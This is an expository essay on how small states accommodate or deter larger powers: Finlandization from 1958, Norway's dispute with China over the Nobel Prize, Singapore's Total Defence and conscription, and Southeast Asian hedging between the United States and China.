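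## How accommodation changes politics and speech at home, from 1958

Finland's 1948 treaty with the Soviet Union dealt with military help against an attack and gave Moscow no say in who sat in the Finnish cabinet or what Finnish newspapers printed. From 1958 the Soviet Union influenced both, and much of that influence came through decisions Finns made themselves. Some feared how Moscow would react, and others found its approval useful against their rivals.

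### The history of the word

The Austrian foreign minister Karl Gruber seems to have been the first to speak of Finlandization. In the 1950s he publicly compared his occupied country with Finland and judged Finland worse off, according to *Why Finlandization Is a Terrible Model For Ukraine* (Ruokonen, 2022). *The Silent Estate?*, English Phrasings' review of the historian Esko Salminen's 1996 book on the Finnish press, instead credits the Berlin political scientist Richard Löwenthal with coining the term in 1966.

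A few years later, West German conservatives used the term "Finlandization" against Chancellor Willy Brandt, who was seeking better relations with the Soviet bloc. Franz Josef Strauss and others warned that his policy would leave West Germany "Finlandized", independent in name but obedient to Moscow. Critics of détente then extended the warning to all of western Europe. Holmila and Ahonen argue that the word revealed more about the anxieties of the people who used it than about Finland. That is a fair account of its origin, but the term can still describe something real even though it began as a smear.

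Many Finns found the term "Finlandization" insulting. They objected that foreigners had turned a policy with its own history into a general theory of how weak states behave, ignoring the circumstances. In 1988, when some observers were recommending the Finnish example to eastern Europe, a foreign ministry official replied that "our experience is not exportable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*.

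Finns also disagreed about whether the charge of Finlandization was true, and Lanko (2021), in *Finlandization, Neutrality, or Kekkoslovakia?*, traces this disagreement through the words they used. People who rejected the charge tended to use a loanword, *finlandisointi*. By the end of the Cold War, many Finns thought the charge was true, and they used a native word, *suomettuminen*. The term Finlandization still offends. When President Emmanuel Macron of France reportedly mentioned Finlandization as an option for Ukraine in February 2022, a former Finnish prime minister objected publicly.

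### The cabinet that fell in 1958

Urho Kekkonen became president in 1956, beating the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm by 151 electoral votes to 149. In August 1958 Fagerholm formed a five-party government without Kekkonen's support. It left out the communists, who had won about a quarter of the vote in July. Moscow distrusted eight of the fifteen ministers. The Social Democrats had backed the war against the Soviet Union and competed with the communists for control of the trade unions.

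Moscow put pressure on Finland without ever threatening to invade. It recalled its ambassador and did not replace him, and it stopped talks on trade, fishing and the lease of a canal. Ekedahl reports that it also cut off deliveries of crude oil. Trade between the two countries fell by a fifth and did not regain its 1957 level until 1962. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told Kekkonen directly that Finland needed a different government.

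Fagerholm resigned in December. The next cabinet came from President Kekkonen's Agrarian Party, and Kekkonen largely picked it himself. Khrushchev let Kekkonen know that he trusted the president but not the new ministers.

Holmila and Ahonen contrast this with the years around 1950, when President Paasikivi kept a Social Democratic government in office despite Moscow's constant criticism. The comparison suggests that Soviet displeasure alone was not enough to bring down a cabinet, and that the 1958 cabinet fell partly because the president disliked it too. But most Finnish politicians concluded that no government could last if Moscow opposed it. Ekedahl noted in 1972 that they had since chosen not to test this.

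### The note of 1961 and Honka's withdrawal

Kekkonen faced re-election early in 1962. Several parties, including the Social Democrats and the conservatives, agreed on a joint candidate, the lawyer Olavi Honka. Soviet commentators and Kekkonen's Finnish supporters called Honka's backers anti-Soviet, and the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* predicted another "period of frost" if Honka won.

On 30 October 1961, two and a half months after the Berlin Wall went up, the Soviet Union asked Finland for military consultations under the 1948 treaty, citing a threat from West Germany and its allies. In mid-November Kekkonen arranged to dissolve parliament and hold an early election, in which the parties behind Honka would have to campaign against one another. He flew to Novosibirsk, in Siberia, and on 24 November persuaded Khrushchev to put off the consultations. Honka withdrew the same day, and Kekkonen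 easily won the presidential election.

Holmila and Ahonen write that the Finns rejected the Soviet request. Ruokonen writes that Khrushchev insisted the two sides were only delaying the consultations, so Moscow could raise them again whenever it liked. Finland had avoided the talks, but the threat of them remained, as did the impression that only Kekkonen could deal with it.

Historians still argue about whether Kekkonen invited the note. Hannu Rautkallio maintains that Kekkonen staged the crisis with Soviet help, while Kekkonen's biographer Juhani Suomi defends him. Kekkonen gained a great deal from the note, which is consistent with the accusation, but he would have gained just as much if Moscow had acted on its own to keep a president it trusted. The tension over Berlin gave Moscow another motive. The answer matters more for Kekkonen's reputation than for Finnish democracy, because in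 either case a foreign government's note helped remove the main opposition candidate before anyone had voted.

### What Moscow's trust was worth

After 1958 the Social Democrats stayed out of government for almost eight years. By 1965 their leaders feared that the party would stagnate, and they sent Väinö Leskinen, once a leader of its anti-Soviet wing, to negotiate with Soviet officials. Ekedahl reports that a senior Soviet official set three conditions in April 1966: the party should govern with the communists, support Kekkonen's next re-election, and admit its past errors in foreign policy. Leskinen denied that the Soviets had demanded anything, but the party met all three conditions.

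In 1970 voters moved clearly to the right. Moscow indicated that it would dislike any change in the coalition, and the same parties formed the next government. The conservatives were out of government from 1966 to 1987, although by the end of the 1970s they were the second-largest party.

This was little more than a veto. Moscow could keep a party out of government, but it could not decide who got in, and it had little influence on domestic laws or on appointments below the top level. The veto also depended on Finns who found it useful. According to the Soviet diplomat Yuri Deryabin, whose memoirs Holmila and Ahonen cite, Finnish politicians knew that Moscow sorted them into friends and enemies, and they used this against one another.

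Kekkonen gained the most, because Soviet leaders trusted him personally and he could present himself as the one man able to keep Finland safe. Voting against him began to look dangerous. In January 1973 parliament voted 170 to 28 for a special law that extended his term by four years without an election. The government was then trying to get Soviet consent to a trade agreement with the European Economic Community, and Ekedahl thinks this largely explains why politicians wanted to keep him. Supporters of the law called its opponents in parliament the extreme right. Kekkonen stayed in office until illness forced him out in 1981.

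Other politicians copied Kekkonen's methods. Before the 1982 presidential election, the chairman of his party talked with Soviet officials about trade deals that would have helped the party's candidate. When this became known years later, a parliamentary committee rejected charges of treason. Holmila and Ahonen point out that all the large parties had tried to profit from their Soviet contacts, so a prosecution would have been awkward for all of them.

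### How self-censorship worked

In 1944 the Finnish government had libraries take more than 20,000 books off their shelves because they might seem hostile to the Soviet Union. It lifted most of these restrictions in 1958. In the following decades the press and publishers limited what they published, mostly without being ordered to.

Finnish journalists could not be sure what was forbidden. The 1947 peace treaty barred organisations that spread hostile propaganda against the Soviet Union. A 1948 law made publicly denigrating a foreign state punishable by up to two years in prison, but prosecutors used it only twice. In one case, a court fined two journalists over a story suggesting that Stalin's persecution had caused the death of Andrei Zhdanov, the former head of the Allied Control Commission. There was no official censorship of newspapers, so there was no list of banned subjects. Finnish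 officials made suggestions, Soviet spokesmen issued "reminders", and the Soviet embassy's press department read the papers closely.

Finnish editors and publishers had to guess what they could safely publish, and they became more cautious. In 1963 the publisher Tammi brought out Alexander Solzhenitsyn's novel about a Soviet labour camp, *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, with a letter on the cover made of barbed wire. In 1974 it refused to publish his *Gulag Archipelago*, after advice from the prime minister, Kalevi Sorsa, and the Finnish translation appeared in Stockholm. The authorities could be just as nervous. They banned the film of *Ivan Denisovich* in 1972, and when Swedish television showed it, the Finnish Broadcasting Company switched off a transmitter on Åland so that people there could not watch.

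People also benefited from being cautious. Kekkonen could make or end careers, and support for his policy became a test of patriotism. Opponents risked being called fascists. The economist Tauno Tiusanen, who had described how badly the Soviet economy was doing, felt safer leaving the country. Editors lost little by dropping a story, since readers never knew about it, but could be blamed for whatever Moscow did next if they printed it.

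After some years of self-censorship, readers could no longer tell what was missing. During the 1970s people gradually stopped mentioning in public that the Soviet Union had invaded Finland in 1939. Kekkonen claimed in 1973 that Finland could have avoided the Winter War by signing a treaty like that of 1948 in 1938, and schoolbooks were changed to fit this version. Many people knew better from their own families, but when everyone keeps quiet, nobody can tell who agrees and who is only being careful. Václav Havel described a similar situation through a greengrocer who displays a slogan he does not believe, an example Mark Carney recalled in 2026.

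Salminen's book covers 1968 to 1991 and looks closely at how the press handled Solzhenitsyn's exile, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and events in the Baltic states. It concludes that Moscow could influence state radio and television fairly easily, but that the newspapers were numerous and independent. In Salminen's view, many journalists censored themselves to preserve the freedom of the press by giving the Soviet Union no reason to demand real controls.

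Some editors probably did think this way, and Finland never got a censorship office. But the argument is hard to check, because editors who never print a risky story cannot find out whether it would have done harm. One late test came in 1985, when a publisher was preparing to release the diaries of Paasikivi, the founder of the postwar policy, which were full of bitter remarks about the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador and President Mauno Koivisto both tried to stop publication. The publisher went ahead, and the only consequence was a Soviet protest.

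### What stayed free

Finnish elections remained free and secret, and Moscow's preferred candidate could lose badly. In November 1981 *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, endorsed Ahti Karjalainen to succeed Kekkonen as president, and *Time* used the endorsement to explain Finlandization to American readers. But Karjalainen's party chose another candidate, and the country elected Koivisto, a Social Democrat.

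Finnish leaders also refused to hold joint military exercises when the Soviet Union pressed for them in 1974 and 1978. The commander of the armed forces, Lauri Sutela, sometimes withheld information from Kekkonen in case he gave way.

In trade, Finland was closer to the West than it looked. It was the fifth-largest seller of high technology to the Soviet Union in 1981, but *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) found from archives and interviews that the country largely kept to the American-led embargo on strategic goods. The government did this discreetly, through export licences and the central bank's control of payments. It feared American retaliation, but it also wanted to depend less on Moscow. Finland's security police also worked with American and British intelligence against the KGB. The British ambassador wrote in 1980 that accommodation was "only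 a tactical expedient" for keeping the country independent.

The diplomat and historian Max Jakobson often said that ordinary Finns were fairly immune to Finlandization, and there are signs that he was right. Time reported that 92 per cent of Finns studied English, while employers struggled to find Russian speakers because young people thought it unpatriotic to learn the language. Finns read Western books, watched Western films and took holidays in the West.

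Ekedahl found that most Finns considered the policy necessary and successful, so this evidence about tastes and loyalties does not show that most of them opposed it. The policy was also profitable. By 1981 the Soviet Union took almost a quarter of Finland's exports and supplied about two-thirds of its oil, which Finland paid for in manufactured goods.

### Norway, the Dalai Lama and trade with China

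China has never been able to threaten Norway or France with invasion, so their disputes with China give some idea of what economic pressure alone can do.

In October 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese writer serving an eleven-year prison sentence. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, but the government does not control it. China still punished the government by freezing high-level contacts and suspending talks on a free trade agreement. Chinese inspectors held up Norwegian salmon, which lost most of its share of the Chinese market, although traders apparently brought some in through Vietnam and Hong Kong.

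When the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, visited Oslo in May 2014, no minister would meet him. The speaker of parliament, a former head of its Tibet committee, also declined. In December 2016 Norway and China restored relations with a joint statement. Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's "core interests", and to do its best to avoid future damage to relations. Liu Xiaobo, the jailed Chinese dissident who had won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, died in custody seven months later, and Norwegian critics complained that their government had said very little about his treatment.

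China regularly warns governments not to receive the Dalai Lama, and economists have also used his travels to measure the punishment for doing so. In *Paying a Visit*, Fuchs and Klann (2010) examined exports to China from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008. They used a *gravity model*, which predicts trade from the size of two economies and the distance between them, to test whether a country sold less than expected in the year of a meeting or the year after. They estimated this with *fixed effects*, which compares each country with itself over time, and with *feasible generalised least squares* (FGLS), which also adjusts for uneven variation between countries and for links between one year and the next.

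| Who met the Dalai Lama, 2002–2008 | Change in exports to China, fixed effects | Change in exports to China, FGLS |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state or government | −16.9% | −8.1% |
| Any member of the government | −12.5% | −5.7% |
| Nobody (a visit without official meetings) | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The fall was mainly in machinery and transport equipment, and it disappeared in the second year after a meeting. Fuchs and Klann found no reliable effect from 1991 to 2001. China was poorer then, and it joined the World Trade Organization only in December 2001.

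The two methods give estimates of quite different sizes. A government that sells a lot to China may also avoid the Dalai Lama for that reason, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Fuchs and Klann therefore also used the number of Tibet support groups in a country and the Dalai Lama's travel schedule, which make a meeting more likely but should not affect exports directly. The journal version, *Paying a visit* (2013), reports that the main result holds.

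A later study, *How Do Firms Respond to Political Tensions?* (Lin, Hu and Fuchs, 2016), found a more limited effect in monthly Chinese customs records for machinery and transport equipment from 2000 to 2006. Imports fell mostly in the second quarter after a meeting and then recovered. State-owned firms bought less, as did foreign-invested firms to a smaller extent, but private Chinese firms did not. One of the three economists had also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent check. Neither study covers the years after 2008, during which China's economy has grown much larger.

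Even the highest estimated loss is small for a whole country. If 5 per cent of a country's exports go to China, losing 16.9 per cent of them for two years means losing less than 1 per cent of total exports. Yet many leaders have avoided the Dalai Lama, and he said in 2007 that they did so to protect trade. One reason is that the losses fall on a few large exporters, who can complain loudly. Another is that nobody knows beforehand how severely China will retaliate. The estimates also come only from countries that took the risk, and a more dependent country might suffer more. But some governments, like Finland's after 1958, have probably given up more than they had to because they did not want to test how the larger power would respond.

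### Telling prudence from distortion

Finland officially kept quiet about the Soviet invasions of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Finns argued that condemning them would not have helped the victims. Condemnation by Western governments did not stop the invasions either. This is a reasonable defence of a government's silence at the United Nations, but it does not justify teaching children a false history of their own country.

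It matters who decides what is too dangerous to say. Paasikivi wanted Finns to understand why the country had to respect Soviet security interests, but he did not expect them all to agree. Kekkonen wanted their support, and he stayed in power partly by defining what would upset Moscow. His judgement may often have been correct, but others could not rely on it because he had so much to gain. The generals and ministers who refused joint exercises had less personal stake in such judgements.

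It also matters whether people can argue about the limits. Norwegian newspapers and opposition politicians attacked the 2016 statement freely, and voters could judge the government on it. In Finland in the 1970s, someone who said that the country was being too careful was likely to be called anti-Soviet, which made a mistaken limit very hard to correct. But Norway promised to avoid "any future damage" without specifying what would count as damage, so its officials have to guess, as Finnish editors did.

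Finland's limits on speech tightened as the Soviet danger fell, although prudent limits should have loosened. Ekedahl judged in 1972 that a Soviet invasion had become steadily less likely since the war, and reported that the Soviet share of Finnish exports had dropped from about 18 to 12 per cent since 1960. Over roughly the same period, Tammi went from publishing Solzhenitsyn to refusing him. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 may have revived some of the fear, but by then many Finnish careers also depended on keeping the limits in place. The law against denigrating foreign states stayed in the criminal code until 1995, four years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

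## Singapore's total defence since 1965

Singapore's leaders have talked about their country's vulnerability since it became independent on 9 August 1965, and have used it to justify conscription and heavy spending on arms. No neighbour has attacked Singapore in that time. Finnish leaders in the 1970s, by contrast, discouraged public talk of the Soviet threat.

### A city with nowhere to retreat

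In 1965 Singapore was a port city of fewer than two million people, on an island off the southern tip of the Malay Peninsula. It had joined the Federation of Malaysia in 1963 and left after two years of political and ethnic tension. According to *Cablegram from Critchley to Hasluck* (1965), the Malaysian prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, told the Australian envoy on the day of the separation that "we hold the upper hand" and that if Singapore had not agreed to leave amicably, the only alternative would have been to send in troops.

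Water gave Malaysia its strongest leverage over Singapore, which had not been self-sufficient since the 1920s and relied on two contracts with the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, insisted that both governments guarantee these contracts in the separation agreement, which gave them the force of a treaty, as Tan (2019) explains in *International Law, History & Policy*. Even so, according to The ASEAN Post's *Water war of words*, the Tunku reportedly said that Malaysia could threaten to turn off the supply if Singapore's foreign policy harmed Malaysian interests.

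Indonesia was meanwhile fighting an undeclared war, known as Confrontation, against the new federation. In March 1965 two Indonesian marines bombed a bank building in Singapore, killing three people, by Lee's account.

At independence in 1965, Singapore had two infantry battalions of about 1,000 men each. Most of the soldiers were Malaysian, as was the brigadier who commanded them. Singapore relied for its defence on the British, who kept large bases on the island. In December 1965 the defence minister, Goh Keng Swee, told parliament that without British forces any neighbour within a thousand miles could easily overrun the country. Britain announced in July 1967 that it would leave, and it withdrew most of its forces by the end of 1971. Singapore also lost a major source of income, because the bases had supplied over 20 per cent of national output, according to SG101's *Withdrawal of British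 Forces*, and more than 30,000 jobs, according to SG101's *British Military Withdrawal*.

### The poisonous shrimp

In a 1966 speech at the University of Singapore, Lee quoted a Chinese proverb that big fish eat small fish and small fish eat shrimps. Some shrimps survive, he said, because they are poisonous, and "if you eat them, you will get digestive upsets". Petir's *LKY's 1966 poisonous shrimp analogy* (2022), an article on the website of Lee's party, which has governed Singapore since 1959, quotes the speech.

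Lee was describing an attacker that could conquer Singapore but would regret it. In terms of the earlier inequality, the poison raises C, the attacker's losses. It probably lowers V too, because Singapore's value lay mostly in its port, businesses and skilled workers, which street fighting would ruin or scatter. This damage would matter less to an attacker that wanted to get rid of a troublesome neighbour than to one that wanted a working port.

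The "poisonous shrimp" strategy is flawed because it hurts an attacker most after Singapore has already lost. Ong (2018) notes in *S'pore must be a 'poisonous shrimp' to survive* that Singapore would still suffer serious damage. The threat is also hard to believe. Once the enemy holds the city, further resistance would mainly kill Singaporeans and destroy their homes, so the government would have good reason to surrender. An attacker that expects this will take the threat less seriously.

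Singapore has nowhere to fall back to, unlike Switzerland, whose army could plan in 1940 to give up the lowlands and fight on from the Alps. In the 1980s, Ong writes, Singapore's strategy shifted towards pre-emptive strikes, so that its forces could hit an enemy before it reached the island. Petir, citing a defence ministry article, calls the force of the early 1980s a "porcupine" and its high-technology successor a "dolphin", quick and clever enough to kill a shark. The current defence minister, Chan (2026), gave parliament the same geographical reasons in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*. He said that Singapore has no hinterland to provide early warning and no room to regroup, and that its air and sea routes pass through other countries' space.

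A force that can win early is a more convincing deterrent than one meant for retaliation, since using it would save the country. But it also makes a crisis more dangerous, because if both sides think striking first brings a large advantage, each has a reason to attack before it is certain that the other wants war. Much of Singapore's water comes from Johor, the nearest land beyond its border.

### Conscripts, reservists and weapons

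Singapore had too few people for a large professional army, so Parliament passed a conscription law in March 1967. A British attempt to introduce conscription in 1954 had led to clashes between students and police. The first 900 full-time conscripts began training that August, while the rest of the roughly 9,000 eligible men served part-time. Several governments declined to help train them, and Goh eventually persuaded Israel to send instructors.

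Men still serve for two years, usually from the age of 18, and then join the reserves. According to Chan, the government can mobilise 250,000 reservists in a country of about six million residents. This gives Singapore a large army in wartime without the expense of maintaining one in peacetime, but the reserves take time to assemble, which is a disadvantage for a country that expects little warning.

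The government buys advanced weapons abroad, mostly from the West, and develops some of its own. In January 2026 the US State Department approved the sale of four P-8A maritime patrol aircraft and eight torpedoes for $2.3 billion (Nishanth P and Sankar, 2026, *Singapore announces defence budget increase*). Chan wants cheap drones alongside the expensive systems, because shooting down every drone with a missile would be ruinously expensive.

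The government budgeted S$24.93 billion (about US$19.5 billion) for defence in the 2026 financial year. The Ministry of Finance's *Analysis of Revenue and Expenditure* (2026) puts total spending by ministries at S$137.32 billion, so defence takes about 18 per cent, more than health or education. Defence spending is also about 3 per cent of GDP. The prime minister expects to keep it near that level but would spend more if necessary, according to Singapore Budget's *Protect Our Security And Sustainability*.

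Singapore's defence spending has grown much faster than its share of GDP. The defence budget is 87 per cent larger than actual spending in 2020, which was about 2.7 per cent of GDP. Economic growth matters so much to the strategy because a fixed share of a growing economy buys more weapons every year without visibly increasing the burden on voters.

### What Total Defence asks of civilians

In 1984 the government introduced Total Defence, which it adapted from Swiss and Swedish practice. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Sustaining Total Defence in Singapore* says that it was at first mainly a way to mobilise the country behind the armed forces if another state attacked. It later expanded to cover terrorism, epidemics and foreign influence campaigns. It began with five pillars, and the government added a sixth, digital defence, in February 2019. The table draws on the defence ministry's own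 description, *What is Total Defence?*

| Pillar | Danger | What it asks of civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Armed attack | Serve if conscripted, and support relatives and employees who serve |
| Civil | Emergency services that cannot be everywhere | Spot threats, know what to do and help others until the services arrive |
| Economic | A slump, or an attempt to strangle trade | Keep the economy competitive and working through a crisis |
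| Social | Conflict between ethnic or religious groups | Build trust with people from other groups |
| Psychological | Loss of the will to resist | Stay committed to the country under pressure |
| Digital (from 2019) | Cyberattacks and false information | Protect their systems and act responsibly online |

Some of what Singapore asks of its people under total defence is hard to tell apart from ordinary good citizenship. It has a military purpose because an enemy could defeat Singapore without defeating its army, for instance by cutting off supplies or setting its Chinese majority and its Malay and Indian minorities against each other. A reservist is also less likely to report for duty if his family has no water or his employer punishes him for leaving.

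The government tests some of this through an exercise called SG Ready, which in February 2024 simulated the loss of power, water, food supplies and digital connections. More than 800 organisations, schools and units took part the following year. Such exercises can reveal weak points in a company's plans, but not how people would behave under bombardment.

In 1972 Singapore also amended its constitution to require two-thirds of the votes in a referendum before the country can merge with another state or give up control of its police or armed forces. The law minister, E. W. Barker, warned that foreigners might fund a political party that would win an election and then propose a "merger" that was really a takeover.

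### Protection besides arms

Foreign trade and investment give other countries a reason to want Singapore left alone. An invasion would endanger foreign companies' factories and offices and disrupt one of the world's busiest shipping routes. Malaysian and Indonesian businesses also use Singapore's port and banks, so their countries gain from its independence. But Singapore's dependence on trade also lets a neighbour hurt it without invading, by obstructing ships or aircraft.

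The Five Power Defence Arrangements of 1971, which link Singapore and Malaysia with Britain, Australia and New Zealand, partly replaced British protection. The five countries still hold regular exercises, most recently Bersama Shield in 2026 (RSIS 2026). If someone attacks or threatens Singapore or Malaysia, the other three are obliged only to consult on a response, as were the signatories of the 1962 agreement on Laos's neutrality.

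The arrangements may do more to restrain Malaysia than to deter other states. According to another RSIS commentary (2026), they give Malaysia's forces experience with modern military technology and let Malaysia cooperate closely with Western forces while keeping a neutral foreign policy. Malaysia would lose these benefits if it attacked a fellow member.

Since 1990 Singapore has also let American ships and aircraft use its bases, under an agreement that the two countries have extended to 2035. The agreement does not oblige the United States to defend Singapore, but an attacker would have to consider how Washington might react to losing access.

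Chan says Singapore can rely only on itself, not on anyone's security guarantees. This accurately describes its legal position but leaves out the British, Australian and New Zealand troops who helped defend Malaysia and Singapore during Confrontation. Singaporeans of Lee's generation also remembered February 1942, when the British failed to hold the island against Japan. During that campaign, British troops blew up the causeway to the mainland, along with the pipeline that carried the city's water.

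### Whether deterrence kept the peace

In an interview for a 2011 book, a journalist told Lee that Malaysians thought a war with Singapore would make no sense. Lee replied that they thought so because they assumed Singapore could defend itself. He may have been right, but by that reasoning peace always proves that deterrence works, even if no neighbour ever considered an attack. The crises between Singapore and its neighbours are better evidence of whether deterrence works.

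Singapore's worst disputes with Malaysia came before it had much of an army. In February 1966 a Malaysian battalion refused to leave the camp of a Singaporean battalion that was away helping Malaysia against Indonesia. Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew believed that Malaysia wanted to keep troops on the island to control his government. Singapore offered arbitration, but Malaysia did not answer. The returning Singaporean soldiers had to live in tents in a park, and the dispute ended only when the British vacated another camp for the Malaysians, who stayed until November 1967.

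That April, Indonesia said it would recognise Singapore as part of its campaign against Malaysia. Lee welcomed this, and Malaysia's deputy prime minister threatened to close the causeway if Singapore established diplomatic relations with Indonesia. Lee then promised in writing to do nothing that would injure Malaysia's interests. By accommodating Malaysia, Singapore settled the matter while giving up little.

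In October 1968 Singapore hanged the two marines who had bombed the bank building, despite a personal appeal from Indonesia's president, Suharto. Lee reasoned that if Singapore gave in while British troops still protected it, its neighbours could bully it after the troops left. A mob ransacked the Singaporean embassy in Jakarta, Indonesia announced trade sanctions, and its marine commander said he would lead an invasion. An Indonesian general, Ali Murtopo, later told Singapore's ambassador that he had personally stopped marines on the nearby island of Batam from attacking. Murtopo had an interest in taking credit, but if his account is true, the decision not to attack depended more on politics in the Indonesian army than on Singapore's conscripts, the first of whom had been called up only 14 months earlier. British troops were probably a stronger deterrent than the conscripts. Relations did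 not fully recover until 1973, when Lee visited Indonesia and scattered flowers on the marines' graves.

Singapore's army can therefore explain little of the country's survival before the 1970s, and by then its neighbours had less reason to attack. Indonesia and Malaysia had made peace in August 1966. A year later, they joined Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines in founding the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), nine days before Singapore's first conscripts started training. Because regional cooperation and conscription began so close together, we cannot use the dates to separate the effects of cooperation from those of deterrence.

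Suharto's Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, when the territory had weak forces, no strong protector and no seat at the United Nations, which lends some support to Singapore's fears. But Brunei, a small oil state whose only land border is with Malaysia, has survived since independence in 1984 without conscription, although it hosts a British Gurkha battalion. ASEAN membership does not guarantee peace between members. Thailand and Cambodia, which both belong to it, fought over their border in 2025 with rockets and fighter jets.

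Later disputes over water fit both explanations. In the early 2000s Malaysia argued that the price of 3 sen per thousand gallons was unfair and proposed 60 sen, then 3 ringgit. Singapore's foreign minister, S. Jayakumar, replied that if Malaysia could change the price alone, it could set any price, and no agreement between the two countries would be worth anything. According to SIIA, a Singaporean think tank, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, raised the issue again in 2018. Malaysia has never cut off the supply. It may fear Singapore's army, but it also has a reputation for keeping treaties to protect, and Johor buys back some of the treated water. Singapore has further reduced the threat by building desalination and water recycling plants.

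The most likely reason Singapore has avoided war with its neighbours is that peace with Indonesia and cooperation in ASEAN removed most of the motives for it, while Singapore's forces made military threats a poor way to settle the remaining disputes. The army may have mattered most as insurance against a hostile government coming to power next door, since it would have been too late to start preparing then.

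### What it has cost

The defence budget understates the expense of conscription because it includes conscripts' allowances but not the wages and studies they give up for two years. The burden also falls almost entirely on men.

Singapore does not recognise conscientious objection, and it has imprisoned Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse to serve. The wider effect on liberty is harder to measure. If national unity is part of defence, a government can treat its critics as a security problem. Barker warned in 1972 about foreign money in politics, after small opposition parties had called for reunification with Malaysia. Lee complained in 2011 that young reporters who doubted the danger would raise a generation in "a dream world of security". Since 2019, when Singapore added a digital pillar to total defence, a law has let ministers order corrections to online statements they consider false. Some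 of these dangers are real, but the party that defines them also benefits from them at elections, as Kekkonen did in Finland.

Singapore's neighbours have reasons for suspicion as well. The government tried to keep the Israeli instructors' presence quiet because both larger neighbours have Muslim majorities. The shift towards pre-emption created a more lasting problem, because forces that can fight beyond the border could also start a war there, and Malaysia has only Singapore's word that they will not. The two defence ministers meet regularly through ASEAN and the Five Power arrangements, according to MINDEF's *Singapore and Malaysia Defence Ministers Reaffirm Warm and Longstanding Defence Ties*. These meetings make it easier to explain an exercise or a mobilisation before the other side mistakes it for an attack.

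## Hedging between the United States and China since the 1990s

Singapore gives American warships and aircraft access to its bases, while China is its largest trading partner. Most of its neighbours have also kept up ties with both powers since the end of the Cold War. This is called hedging, a term from finance, where investors give up some profit to limit a possible loss.

### Why neither older strategy fitted

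During the Cold War, many governments in Southeast Asia knew which great power threatened them. By the 1990s most no longer saw such a threat. Haacke and Ciorciari's *Hedging as Risk Management* (2022) describes this as a change from threats to risks, which are harms that might or might not occur. Governments wondered how the United States would use its unrivalled power and how China would behave as it grew stronger.

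Balancing against China could have turned a large neighbour into an enemy, while bandwagoning with it would have left Southeast Asian states exposed if China later became hostile. They could not be sure of the United States either, which left its last large bases in the Philippines in 1992 after the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty. According to Fulcrum's *When US Leadership Loses Its Sheen*, China came to dominate the region's economy, the United States provided a military counterweight, and ASEAN gave its members enough diplomatic room to avoid choosing between them.

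Hedging makes sense when a small state is unsure which power will come to dominate its region. Suppose, for illustration, that siding with the power that prevails is worth 100 to the state, siding with the other is worth 20, and hedging is worth 70 in either case. If the two powers are equally likely to prevail, picking a side is worth 60 on average, so hedging is better. Picking a side becomes better only when the state is more than 62.5 per cent sure which power will prevail.

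### What counts as hedging

The political scientist Kuik Cheng-Chwee, in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, defines hedging as a way of seeking insurance when the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. In his definition, a hedging state does three things at once:

- **Active neutrality.** It keeps signalling that it will not take sides, so that neither power drags it into a conflict.
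- **Inclusive diversification.** It builds economic and military ties with many countries, so that no single one can coerce it by cutting them off.
- **Adaptive offsets.** It combines measures that work against each other, such as deferring to a power on one issue and defying it on another, to keep a fallback if relations go wrong.

Kuik points out that governments avoid the word "hedging" because announcing that they are insuring against a country would reveal their distrust of it. They prefer terms such as "non-aligned" or "bamboo diplomacy". Outsiders therefore have to infer hedging from what a state does.

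Haacke, in *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia*, objects that Kuik's approach counts almost any mixture of cooperation and resistance as hedging, so nearly every state qualifies. Lim and Cooper (2015), in *Reassessing hedging*, propose a stricter definition that excludes anything a state can do without a security trade-off, such as trading with both powers. Under their definition, a state hedges only if its signals leave the great powers unsure how far it shares their security interests. This gives the state more freedom of action but less protection than a clear alignment would.

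Haacke turns a similar idea into three tests. The following would count against a claim that a state is hedging:

- its leaders describe a great power as harming the country's security now, and not just as a possible danger;
- it builds up its forces, or trains with others, specifically to deter or fight that power;
- it makes clear whose side it would take if relations broke down.

Australia meets none of the three criteria. It openly criticises China's conduct and treats its American alliance as the centre of its defence policy, so even Kuik classes it as balancing. In *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, Korolev sees AUKUS, Australia's 2021 security pact with Britain and the United States, as a sign that Australia had given up hedging. How other states are classified depends heavily on the definition of hedging.

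| | Kuik | Lim and Cooper | Haacke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hedging | Hedging | Balancing against China |
| Malaysia | Hedging | Leaning towards the United States | Hedging |
| Vietnam | Hedging | Leaning towards the United States | Not tested |

The stricter definitions of hedging are more useful for predicting what a state would do in a war, because trade with both sides is weak evidence of that. But they leave out economic pressure, which China used to punish Norway over the Nobel Peace Prize. To withstand such pressure, a state needs other export markets as well as military partners.

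### Singapore and Vietnam

Singapore has no territorial dispute with China. Vietnam fought a border war with China in 1979 and disputes islands and waters with it in the South China Sea, but Vietnam and China both have communist governments. The table shows how Singapore and Vietnam have each hedged between the United States and China.

| | Singapore | Vietnam | Risk it offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
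| Security ties with the United States | Hosts ships and patrol aircraft, and trains troops in America | Growing defence contacts, but no alliance or bases | China controlling the nearby seas |
| Security ties with China | Some joint exercises | Talks that continue during disputes | A clash at sea turning into a war |
| Trade | China is the largest partner, with free trade agreements with both powers | China is the largest supplier and the United States the largest customer | Losing one market or supplier |
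| Investment | Invests heavily in China and receives more from the United States than from anyone else | Large investors include South Korea, Japan and Singapore | Relying on one country's money |
| Public positions | Defends international law and says it will not choose | Rejects alliances and foreign bases | Being drawn into a great-power war |

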